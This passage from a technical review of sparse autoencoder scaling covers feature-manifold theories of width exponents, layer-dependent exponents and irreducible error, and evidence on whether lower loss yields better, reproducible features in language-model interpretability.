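1. Choose the sparsity first. Use a fixed $k$, or adjust the penalty for each run until L0 matches to within a few per cent.
2. At the smallest and largest budgets, tune the learning rate separately for a narrow, a middling and a wide SAE. If the best rates agree within each budget, one rate per budget is enough. If they differ, vary the rate with width too.
3. Repeat the shortest run with half the batch size and the same number of tokens, retuning the learning rate. If the loss falls noticeably, the batch is too large for the sweep.
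4. Scale warmup, decay and sparsity schedules to the length of each run, and take losses only from finished runs unless those settings are constant.
5. Record the dead share of every run, using a sample long enough to catch rare latents. If it rises with width, improve the recipe before fitting a law, or report fits for both nominal and live width.
6. Train several SAEs from different random starts near each minimum, and report the resulting range for the exponent.
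7. Before the final run, train SAEs at half and at twice the predicted best width on the largest budget that is affordable for a test, with the learning rate tuned for each.

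## Why error falls as a power of width

The laws in the earlier sections are curves fitted to measured errors and don't explain why an SAE's error falls as a power of its width, or what determines the exponent. The best split of compute depends on that exponent, so a developer who has measured it at one layer needs to know whether it will hold at another.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer one explanation. They adapt a model that Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, developed for neural networks in general. In their version, an SAE has $n$ latents to divide among the features of the subject model. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss it causes when present if the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. Training then amounts to choosing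 the division that minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n .$$

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, so the losses for individual features add up. They make both assumptions for convenience, although absorption violates the first and superposition violates the second.

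### One latent per feature

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at strength 1. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and a second latent would not reduce the loss further. The best SAE with $n$ latents therefore gives one latent to each of the $n$ most common features.

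Now suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, with $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ for the $i$-th most common feature. The reconstruction error comes entirely from the features without a latent:

$$\sum_{i>n} c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_n^\infty c\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha} .$$

The error is a power law in width, and its exponent comes from how quickly features become rarer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, four times as many latents remove about half of the remaining error:

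| Latents | Error, as a share of the error with no latents |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36.0% |
| 16 | 18.8% |
| 64 | 9.5% |
| 256 | 4.8% |

In this picture, the exponent depends only on the feature frequencies, so it should be the same at every sparsity, but in OpenAI's joint law it rises with $k$. A TopK SAE also has a fixed number of active latents to share among all the features on a token, so its losses don't separate neatly by feature.

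### Features that fill a region

Some features have more than one dimension. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold, and an SAE can use many latents to represent one.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct every point. But SAEs with 8 or 24 latents had a slightly lower total loss, because each latent covered a shorter arc and fewer had to be active at once. They call covering the circle this way "tiling the manifold", and the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens.

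Tiling competes with finding new features. Suppose that a manifold is present on 20% of tokens and that its loss falls as $m^{-0.05}$ with the number of latents $m$ spent on it. Once it has 100 latents, one more reduces the average loss by about

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 100^{-1.05} \approx 0.00008 .$$

If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a one-latent feature must be present on at least one token in 12,600 for learning it to reduce the loss more than adding another tile. An SAE that minimises its loss would therefore add the tile and leave a rarer feature without a latent.

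To see what happens as SAEs grow, Michaud and colleagues let every feature have the loss curve $L_i = n_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes:

$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta} .$$

Let $D$ be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of these gets about one, so $n_i \approx (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and the total width is

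$$n \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma} .$$

The result depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1, which is the same as whether $\alpha$ is above or below $\beta$.

- If $\alpha < \beta$, the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$, so $n$ is proportional to $D$. Doubling the width doubles the number of features found, and the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, as it did with one latent per feature.
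- If $\beta < \alpha$, the sum approaches a constant, so $D$ grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Most added latents go to features that the SAE already has, and the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

When $\beta < \alpha$, features become rare quickly and extra latents keep lowering the error on a manifold, so tiling a common manifold reduces the loss more than finding another rare feature. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. The loss follows a power law in both regimes, with an exponent equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a good power-law fit doesn't distinguish them.

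One manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed one latent each, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ in the equations gives nearly the same number, and it shows how the share of useful width shrinks:

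| Latents | Features found | Features per 100 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 35 |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 11 |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 2.9 |

### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues say they don't know. Answering the question requires knowing $\alpha$, which depends on the true frequencies of features, and $\beta$, which depends on the shapes of the manifolds.

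To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with 16k latents and −0.57 in one with 32k. They took these slopes to mean that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls as rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$, so the slopes imply $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. The model doesn't make sense with a negative $\alpha$, because the rarest features would then account for most of the loss and the error would not fall as a power of width.

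The slopes may simply come from using too narrow a range of latents. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of latent frequency in GPT-2 small is roughly normally distributed. When latents with this distribution are ranked from most to least frequent, their frequencies fall more and more steeply towards the rare end, so no single exponent describes them. Latents are also an imperfect stand-in for features, because tiling and absorption change how often a latent is active. Michaud and colleagues also give a second estimate, which they call highly speculative, of $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, from the size exponents of language models.

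To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss in the higher-dimensional cases kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. With six to eight dimensions, the slope was about 0.05. That slope probably understates $\beta$, because the loss includes the sparsity penalty. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, even a latent that points exactly at its target leaves a loss of 0.0975, which adding latents cannot remove. The division of latents depends only on the part of the loss that extra latents can reduce, and this part falls faster than the total.

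The result changed when the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2. Both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs then stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because real features vary in intensity, and they think it is probably the best argument that real SAEs avoid the pathological regime.

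Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in trained SAEs. If latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should have very similar decoder directions. For example, 24 latents evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.97 between neighbours. In SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 such latents, but in the one they examined, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. An SAE with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more close pairs, though these could be accidental duplicates.

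The similarity test can detect tiling only when the number of dimensions is small. In eight dimensions, more than 17,000 directions can fit with no two more similar than 0.875. An SAE could therefore use thousands of latents on one of the spheres with a slope of 0.05 without the test flagging any pair.

Later evidence suggests that real SAEs fall between tiling a manifold and learning its axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements of days, temperatures, ages and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses these curves. SAEs represented such manifolds with some latents that respond across the whole manifold and others that respond to only part of it.

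How an SAE represents a manifold depends on sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of manifolds in 128 dimensions. With about four active latents, a compact group of latents represented each manifold. With fewer, the SAE split manifolds among unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents were active for each point. This redundancy uses up width, but the result doesn't show what share of added latents it would take up in a much wider SAE.

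### Exponents that vary by layer

If manifolds affect scaling, a simple argument suggests that the width exponent depends on their number of dimensions. When $m$ latents each cover one patch of a $q$-dimensional region, each patch is about $m^{-1/q}$ across. Halving the patch size takes twice as many latents on a curve but 256 times as many in eight dimensions. The error within a patch is a power of its size, so the exponent should be inversely proportional to $q$. Brill's model uses a power law of this form for each manifold.

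*The Geometric Wall* tested the connection on the Gemma Scope SAEs, across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It estimated four properties of the activations at each layer:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally.
- Curvature measures how much worse a flat approximation becomes when a neighbourhood grows from the 30 nearest activations to the 200 nearest.
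- Tangent variation measures how much the best flat approximation tilts from one activation to the next.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

Intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, while curvature rises through the early layers and then stays high. The width exponent at $k = 50$ is lowest where the activations are most complex. Curvature alone accounts for 98% of the exponent's variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

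Any quantity that changes smoothly with depth would appear to predict the exponent well, so *The Geometric Wall* also held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the other layers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction explains. A negative value means predicting the average would have been more accurate.

| Predictor | 2B, all layers fitted | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers fitted | 9B, held-out blocks |
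|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A curve fitted as a function of depth has to extrapolate to the block of held-out layers, whereas the geometric measures come from those layers directly. A rule based on curvature also transfers between the models. Fitted to the 2B model, it explains 92% of the variation in the 9B model, and fitted to the 9B model, it explains 97% of the variation in the 2B model. Both models belong to the same family, so it is unclear whether the rule would hold for Llama or GPT-4.

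The exponents are less certain than the pattern. At most layers, they come from comparing SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens with wider ones trained on 8 billion, so they reflect training length as well as width.

The fits also left out irreducible error, which explains much of the link between the exponent and curvature. *The Geometric Wall* fitted three layers of the 2B model both with and without an irreducible term. Without the term, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but with it the exponent stayed close to 0.4. Curvature mainly raised the error that remains at large widths, which makes the curve look flatter.

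*The Geometric Wall* used artificial data to separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. It built 150 manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and independently chosen curvature in a 128-dimensional space. It then trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ at five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule for each. For manifolds with seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat manifolds with a normalized MSE below 0.00002.

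### Why some error seems irreducible

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model has to predict a token it hasn't seen. A large enough SAE could reconstruct every activation, so Gao and colleagues expected their scaling law to need no irreducible error term, but their fits were substantially worse without one.

They suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones have exponents closer to zero. At the extreme, part of each activation could be pure noise. Their evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which error fell as $n^{-0.04}$ on Gaussian noise and about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small's activations.

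Suppose an activation mixes two components with these exponents. Widening the SAE from 2,048 latents to about a million removes 80% of the error on the structured component but only 22% of the error on the noise. At large widths, most of the remaining error comes from the noise. On this account, the "irreducible" term in a fitted curve is error that does fall with width, but so slowly that it looks nearly constant over the range researchers can test. Gao and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand the term.

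Curvature provides another explanation for irreducible error, one that doesn't require noise. An SAE with $k$ active latents reconstructs each activation within a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved manifold with $q$ dimensions can bend into as many as $q(q+1)/2$ directions beyond its $q$ tangent directions, so covering all of them can take $q + q(q+1)/2$ active latents. For $q = 15$, at the low end of the layers where *The Geometric Wall* fitted an irreducible term, this is 135, far more than $k = 50$. Among the six layers with such fits, those with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had more irreducible error within each model, which is consistent with this explanation. *The Geometric Wall* calls this suggestive because there are only three layers per model.

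*The Geometric Wall* argues that, at a fixed small $k$, curvature would leave some error even with infinitely many latents, though it leaves open whether this holds for SAEs on real models. The argument is doubtful because in a wider SAE each group of latents can cover a smaller patch, and smaller patches are flatter. But if the patches have 20 dimensions, making the SAE 64 times wider narrows them by only 19%, so the error could look permanent at any width that is practical to train.

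### Moving an optimum to another layer

Under the parametric law, the best width grows with compute $C$ as $C^{b/(a+b)}$, where $a$ is the width exponent and $b$ the data exponent. If $a$ varies by layer, an optimum fitted at one layer may be wrong at another.

Exponents fitted without an irreducible error may overstate how fast the best width grows with the budget. If $b$ is 0.477 at all three Gemma 2 2B layers, the value fitted to SAEs on Llama, those exponents imply that a hundredfold larger budget makes the best SAE 22 times as wide at the least curved layer and 40 times as wide at the most curved. With an irreducible error included, the best width grows 12- to 13-fold at all three. If the irreducible error is real and constant, the second calculation is right, because a constant can't move the minimum of an IsoFLOP profile. Most of the variation in the simpler exponents then has no effect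 on the best split.

Layers can still differ in the size of the width term. If this term is twice as large at one layer as at another and all else is equal, the best SAE for the first layer is about 2.2 times as wide at the same budget. The data term probably varies too. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, and that the best learning rate varied by up to a factor of two between locations. The best SAE for an early layer may therefore be narrower and need a longer run than the best one for a late layer.

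The pathological regime would make the formula misleading in another way. Tiling lowers the width exponent from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and the formula allocates more of a growing budget to width when that exponent is lower. Following it would mean widening SAEs fastest when most of the added latents were going to manifolds that the SAE already represents.

These theories explain little about the data exponent. Michaud and colleagues assume that training finds the best SAE of each width, so their model has no term for training tokens, and *The Geometric Wall* doesn't derive one either. Brill cites a 2021 toy model by Hutter in which learning from features with power-law frequencies produces a power law in the amount of data.

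A similar argument works for SAEs in the one-latent-per-feature case. If an SAE learns a feature after it appears a fixed number of times in the training data, $T$ tokens are enough to learn the $T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ most common features, up to a constant factor. The error from the rest falls as $T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The data exponent is therefore always smaller than the width exponent, and the best number of tokens grows as $n^{1+\alpha}$, faster than width.

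The measurements suggest the opposite. Anthropic found that the best width grows somewhat faster than training length, and OpenAI found that tokens to convergence grow only as about $n^{0.6}$. The law fitted to Llama has a width exponent of 0.486. From that value, this argument predicts a data exponent of 0.33, but the fitted one is 0.477. Real latents probably improve gradually over many tokens, and the common ones account for much of the error, so how long it takes to encounter rare features may have little effect on the loss.

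## Whether lower loss means better features

In the earlier sections, the best split of compute is the one that minimises a loss, but people who use SAEs want latents that match what the subject model represents. Nobody can check that match directly in a real language model, because its true features are unknown. Tests of the latents give indirect evidence, and the SAE with the lowest loss doesn't always do best on them.

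### Evidence for loss as a guide

In the experience of Templeton and colleagues, low-loss dictionaries had other good properties besides interpretable latents. They also tended to have fewer active latents per token and fewer dead or otherwise degenerate ones. The observation comes from SAEs with an L1 coefficient of 5 and may not extend to other ways of enforcing sparsity. When the team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, its proxy measures improved but the latents became less interpretable, for reasons it could not identify. (Anthropic's January 2025 recipe nevertheless uses a tanh penalty.)

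Gao and colleagues tested the latents more directly, in TopK SAEs of several widths and sparsities on GPT-2 small:

- For probing, they used the 61 single-latent classification tasks described earlier.
- For explanation, a program called Neuron to Graph wrote a text pattern for each latent. It takes passages that activate the latent, trims each one to the shortest ending that still works, and checks which tokens it can replace with wildcards. Gao and colleagues scored both precision and recall, because a score based mainly on recall accepts explanations that are too broad. In earlier work, the explanation "stop" scored highly for a latent that was active only after "don't stop" and "can't stop".
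- For ablation, they removed one active latent at a time and estimated what share of the model's next-token scores changed. Removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of them, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the residual stream.

Wider SAEs generally did better on all three tests. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, made the text patterns fit worse, but it improved probing and made the effects of ablation more concentrated. These last two gains reversed at $k = 512$, which is close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions. At that setting, many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

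Gao and colleagues also replaced each latent's value with the value that its text pattern predicted, then ran GPT-2 on the result. SAEs score well on this test only if their latents are both explainable and useful for reconstruction, and wider, sparser SAEs again did better. The patterns can describe only short sequences of tokens, so the test undervalues abstract latents. It also shows that width helps, but not whether it helps more than using the same compute for extra training tokens.

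Gao and colleagues use the limiting case described earlier to show that reconstruction can't be the whole goal. An infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs perfectly but explains nothing. Real SAEs are far from that limit. If activations pointed in every direction of a 768-dimensional space equally often, an SAE with $k = 1$ would need roughly $10^{268}$ latents to reduce its normalized MSE to 0.2. But real activations are much less spread out, so a wide SAE can lower its error by dividing a common region into smaller and smaller parts.

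### Concept frequency and width

To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a particular concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation was specifically about the concept. Their SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name streets in many.

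They then looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more often a concept appeared in text like the SAE's training data, the more likely it was to have its own latent. For all three SAEs, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is about one appearance per million tokens for the narrowest SAE and one per 12 million for the widest. By this rule, the widest SAE's 22 million dead latents did not increase its coverage.

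A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that an SAE may have to see a concept some fixed number of times, $r$, to learn it. The run would then need $r$ billion tokens. For an SAE on Llama-3.1 8B trained with sparse kernels, at about $2d$ FLOPs per latent per token, $r = 100$ gives

$$2 \times 4096 \times 10^9 \times 10^{11} \approx 8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

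Training an 8-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Training one SAE at one layer would thus take more compute than training the model, and with $r = 4{,}000$ it would take about 45 times as much. The width and number of tokens needed both grow in inverse proportion to a concept's frequency, so a concept half as common takes four times the compute.

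This arithmetic is consistent with Templeton and colleagues' belief that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the subject model. They did not calculate how much, and they have no estimate of the number of features. The subject model may have no separate feature for most once-in-a-billion concepts. An SAE can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state together identify New York City.

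The frequency rule also comes from just three SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues did not vary width and training length separately. A longer run at the same width might find rarer concepts.

### Training on one domain

A developer who needs only some of the features can train the SAE on text in which they are common. Suppose a disease appears once in 100 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. Under the frequency rule, the SAE then needs 100,000 live latents instead of 100 million. If the number of training tokens falls by the same factor, training takes a million times less compute. This assumes that the rule depends on frequency in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether it does, because their SAE data closely resembled Claude's training data.

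In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0 tested. They also had latents for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis. Each run used 49 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's runs used at least 80 times as many.

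Some of the improvement may come from how uniform the text was. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example in a standard format. Activations from such text are probably easier to reconstruct than those from varied clinical notes. Still, the result suggests that narrowing the data can help a specialised use more than adjusting the split of compute between width and tokens.

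### Feature splitting and absorption

Widening an SAE can add latents for new concepts or split the ones it already has. Anthropic's SAE with 4 million latents had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the 1-million-latent SAE. A single San Francisco latent at 1 million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million, which is called feature splitting. The two larger SAEs had 2.6 and 11.4 times as many live latents as the smallest, so San Francisco's share of live latents stayed roughly constant. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows that not all of the extra width goes to rarer concepts.

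Splitting is useful to someone looking for Alcatraz and a nuisance to someone who wants a single latent for San Francisco. Absorption does more harm, because a general latent stops responding to some of its own cases. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1, "American city" and "New York", where the second never occurs without the first. An SAE can represent "New York" in two ways:

1. Both latents are active, each with value 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.
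2. One latent points along the sum of the two directions, and the American-city latent stays inactive. The sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

The reconstructions are identical, but the second has a lower loss. Under TopK, it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two, leaving a place for another latent to reduce the error. A wider SAE has room for more city-specific latents, so its general latent can have more gaps. If 50 cities with their own latents made up 80% of all mentions of American cities, the general latent could be inactive on 80% of the mentions it appears to cover. Absorption lowers the loss, so the loss does not reveal these gaps.

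### Probing across width and data

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes a small grid of SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire published to test whether more compute improves probing. The grid contains twelve BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 100$, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their widths span a factor of 16 and their training lengths a factor of 8. Probes are scored by AUROC on 113 classification tasks. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the raw activations reach 0.926.

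All twelve SAEs scored between 0.775 and 0.792. The smallest, with 32,768 latents and 114 million tokens, scored 0.785, and the largest, which took 128 times as much SAE compute, scored 0.781. The grid also contains four pairs with equal SAE compute:

| Narrower SAE | Wider SAE | AUROC, narrower | AUROC, wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents, 455 million tokens | 131,072 latents, 114 million | 0.784 | 0.790 |
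| 32,768 latents, 909 million tokens | 131,072 latents, 227 million | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| 131,072 latents, 455 million tokens | 524,288 latents, 114 million | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| 131,072 latents, 909 million tokens | 524,288 latents, 227 million | 0.778 | 0.780 |

Neither side scores consistently higher. But the scores span only 0.017, and the smallest difference the benchmark could detect in this grid is 0.028. It could miss an improvement that closed a fifth of the gap between the SAEs and the raw activations. The grid therefore rules out a large benefit from width or data at this layer, but not a moderate one.

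A more worrying measurement from the same SAEs shows that wide ones can reach a lower training loss but behave much worse on inputs outside the training data. The training data left out the first position of every sequence, where activations are unusually large. On those tokens, the smallest SAE's error was 8 times its error on ordinary tokens. For the SAE with 524,288 latents trained on 455 million tokens, the ratio was 5,508. Every SAE in the grid stored part of the optimiser's state in 8 bits, which by itself worsens this error. But the ratio also rose with width in SAEs trained at full precision, from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17 at 131,072.

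### Data and reproducibility

If a latent reflects something real in the subject model, another SAE trained on the same model should find it too. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched their latents one-to-one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the 500-million-activation SAE. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

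| Training activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction at 25 and 50 million activations was generally very close to reconstruction at 500 million, so it was a poor indicator of how much the latents would still change. In one loosely matched pair of latents, the one from a 5-million run responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

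The experiment doesn't include a second 500-million run with different starting weights as a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that runs that differed only in random seed shared just 30% or so of their features. Two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues match latents with the same index number, so they may have used the same starting weights for every run. If so, independent runs would agree even less than the table suggests. More data can't guarantee agreement, because Ghosh and colleagues' theorem requires that the best dictionary be unique and that training find it.

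The paper also leaves the number of weight updates unclear. It describes the optimisation steps as fixed across data budgets, but says that the SAEs used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. One pass over 5 million activations would give about 2,400 updates, and one pass over 500 million would give about 244,000. The gains in the table could come from longer training as well as more varied data.

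Ghosh and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on randomly sampled activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to lie far apart. Random sampling gave better reconstruction, but choosing activations that lay far apart gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons with the same amount of data.

### More active latents

Under OpenAI's joint law, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the error more than making the SAE 16 times wider. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how the same change affects individual latents. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the chance that the latent stays active when someone paraphrases the text. They trained TopK SAEs on 10 million tokens from GPT-2, using every combination of three widths and three values of $k$.

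| Setting | Values tested | Mean sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while width made almost no difference. Over the same range of $k$, the reconstruction error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

The cause appears to be the cutoff in TopK. When the scores on either side of the cutoff are almost equal, a small change in wording can swap which latents are active. The gap at the cutoff was below 0.01 in about 10% of examples at $k = 32$ and in 54% at $k = 128$. Under paraphrase, the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, while those farthest from it dropped out less than 1% of the time. Adding a loss term that kept the original latents ranked above their competitors raised the sensitivity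 of rare latents by 8.8 points, with little change in reconstruction.

"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, thousands of times more often than the rare concepts in Anthropic's analysis. The average latent in these SAEs is active on at most $k/n$ of tokens, which ranges from 0.26% to 4.2%. Many of the "rare" latents are therefore ordinary ones, and which latents count as rare changes with $k$. Some latents also respond to specific wording, so a paraphrase should turn them off. The result is a good reason not to choose $k$ by reconstruction error, but it provides little evidence about very rare concepts.

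### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin audited the general quality measures in SAEBench. He repeated each measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, checked the scores of 35 SAEs on artificial data against the data's known features, and followed the scores of several SAEs during training.

Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), did badly. TPP checks whether removing the latents tied to one class harms only that class's classifier. SCR checks whether removing latents can undo a classifier's bias. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. At its standard setting, SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

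The 113-task probing benchmark that Goodfire used was the most reliable measure, but it had trouble separating similar SAEs. In a comparison of four variants of one design, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On the artificial data, nearly every SAE could score above 99% on an ordinary probing test, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with similar probing scores can therefore have latents that differ in real ways.

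This weakens the evidence on both sides. Gao and colleagues call their probing measure "quite noisy", so its improvement with width is less certain than the fall in MSE. Ghosh and colleagues found that TPP and SCR did not improve steadily with data, but these measures can get worse during training, so the result doesn't show that more data is useless. Single-latent probing did improve in one of their ReLU SAEs, from 0.756 at 5 million activations to 0.805 at 500 million. This gain of 0.049 is larger than the 0.035 that Chanin considers the smallest reliable difference for that test, though he measured it on a different SAE.

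MSE separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but a measure can be repeatable without tracking feature quality. All 35 SAEs on artificial data had 4,096 latents, so the audit doesn't show which measures compare SAEs of different widths fairly. It also leaves out absorption, reproducibility and sensitivity to paraphrase.

### How the best split depends on the goal

To maximize concept coverage, width and tokens should grow at the same rate. If a concept with frequency $f$ needs $1/f$ live latents and $r/f$ tokens, the best run has $r$ tokens per latent, and the numbers of latents and tokens both grow as $C^{0.5}$. Under Anthropic's loss-based rule, the number of tokens per latent falls as the budget grows. At some budget it would drop below $r$, and the SAE would have latents for concepts that appeared too rarely in its training data for it to learn.

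Nobody knows what $r$ is. In the Llama runs, the optimum for reconstruction was roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per latent. If $r$ were 1,000, the best SAE for coverage would be 2 to 2.8 times as wide as the best one for reconstruction at the same compute. If $r$ were 32,000, the best SAE for coverage would be narrower by the same factor. One clue is that latents good at the classification tasks began to develop in OpenAI's largest SAE after about 10 billion tokens, or 600 per latent. To measure $r$, researchers would need to fix the width, vary the training length, and count the concepts found. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports doing this.

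The Goodfire grid has no detectable optimum for probing accuracy. A developer who wants only good probes at that layer could use the smallest SAE in the grid, which has about 3,500 tokens per latent and takes less than 1% of the SAE compute of the largest. Other layers and models could differ, and finding a minimum would require a benchmark with much finer resolution.

Narrower SAEs trained for longer are probably more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues trained on 50 million activations, or about 3,000 per latent at 16k latents and 760 at 65k. Both are below the rough optimum for reconstruction, and the share of matching latents was still rising quickly. Where the loss profile is flat, halving the width and doubling the tokens would only slightly harm reconstruction. But Ghosh and colleagues did not compare widths at equal compute, so the gain in reproducibility is a guess.

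The choice of $k$ affects sensitivity to paraphrase much more than width does. Training length may also affect it. In the narrowest SAE that Huang and colleagues tested, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.80 after 200,000 tokens to 0.65 after 10 million. Those are very short runs, and the set of rare latents changes during training, so sensitivity may not keep falling at the lengths developers normally use.
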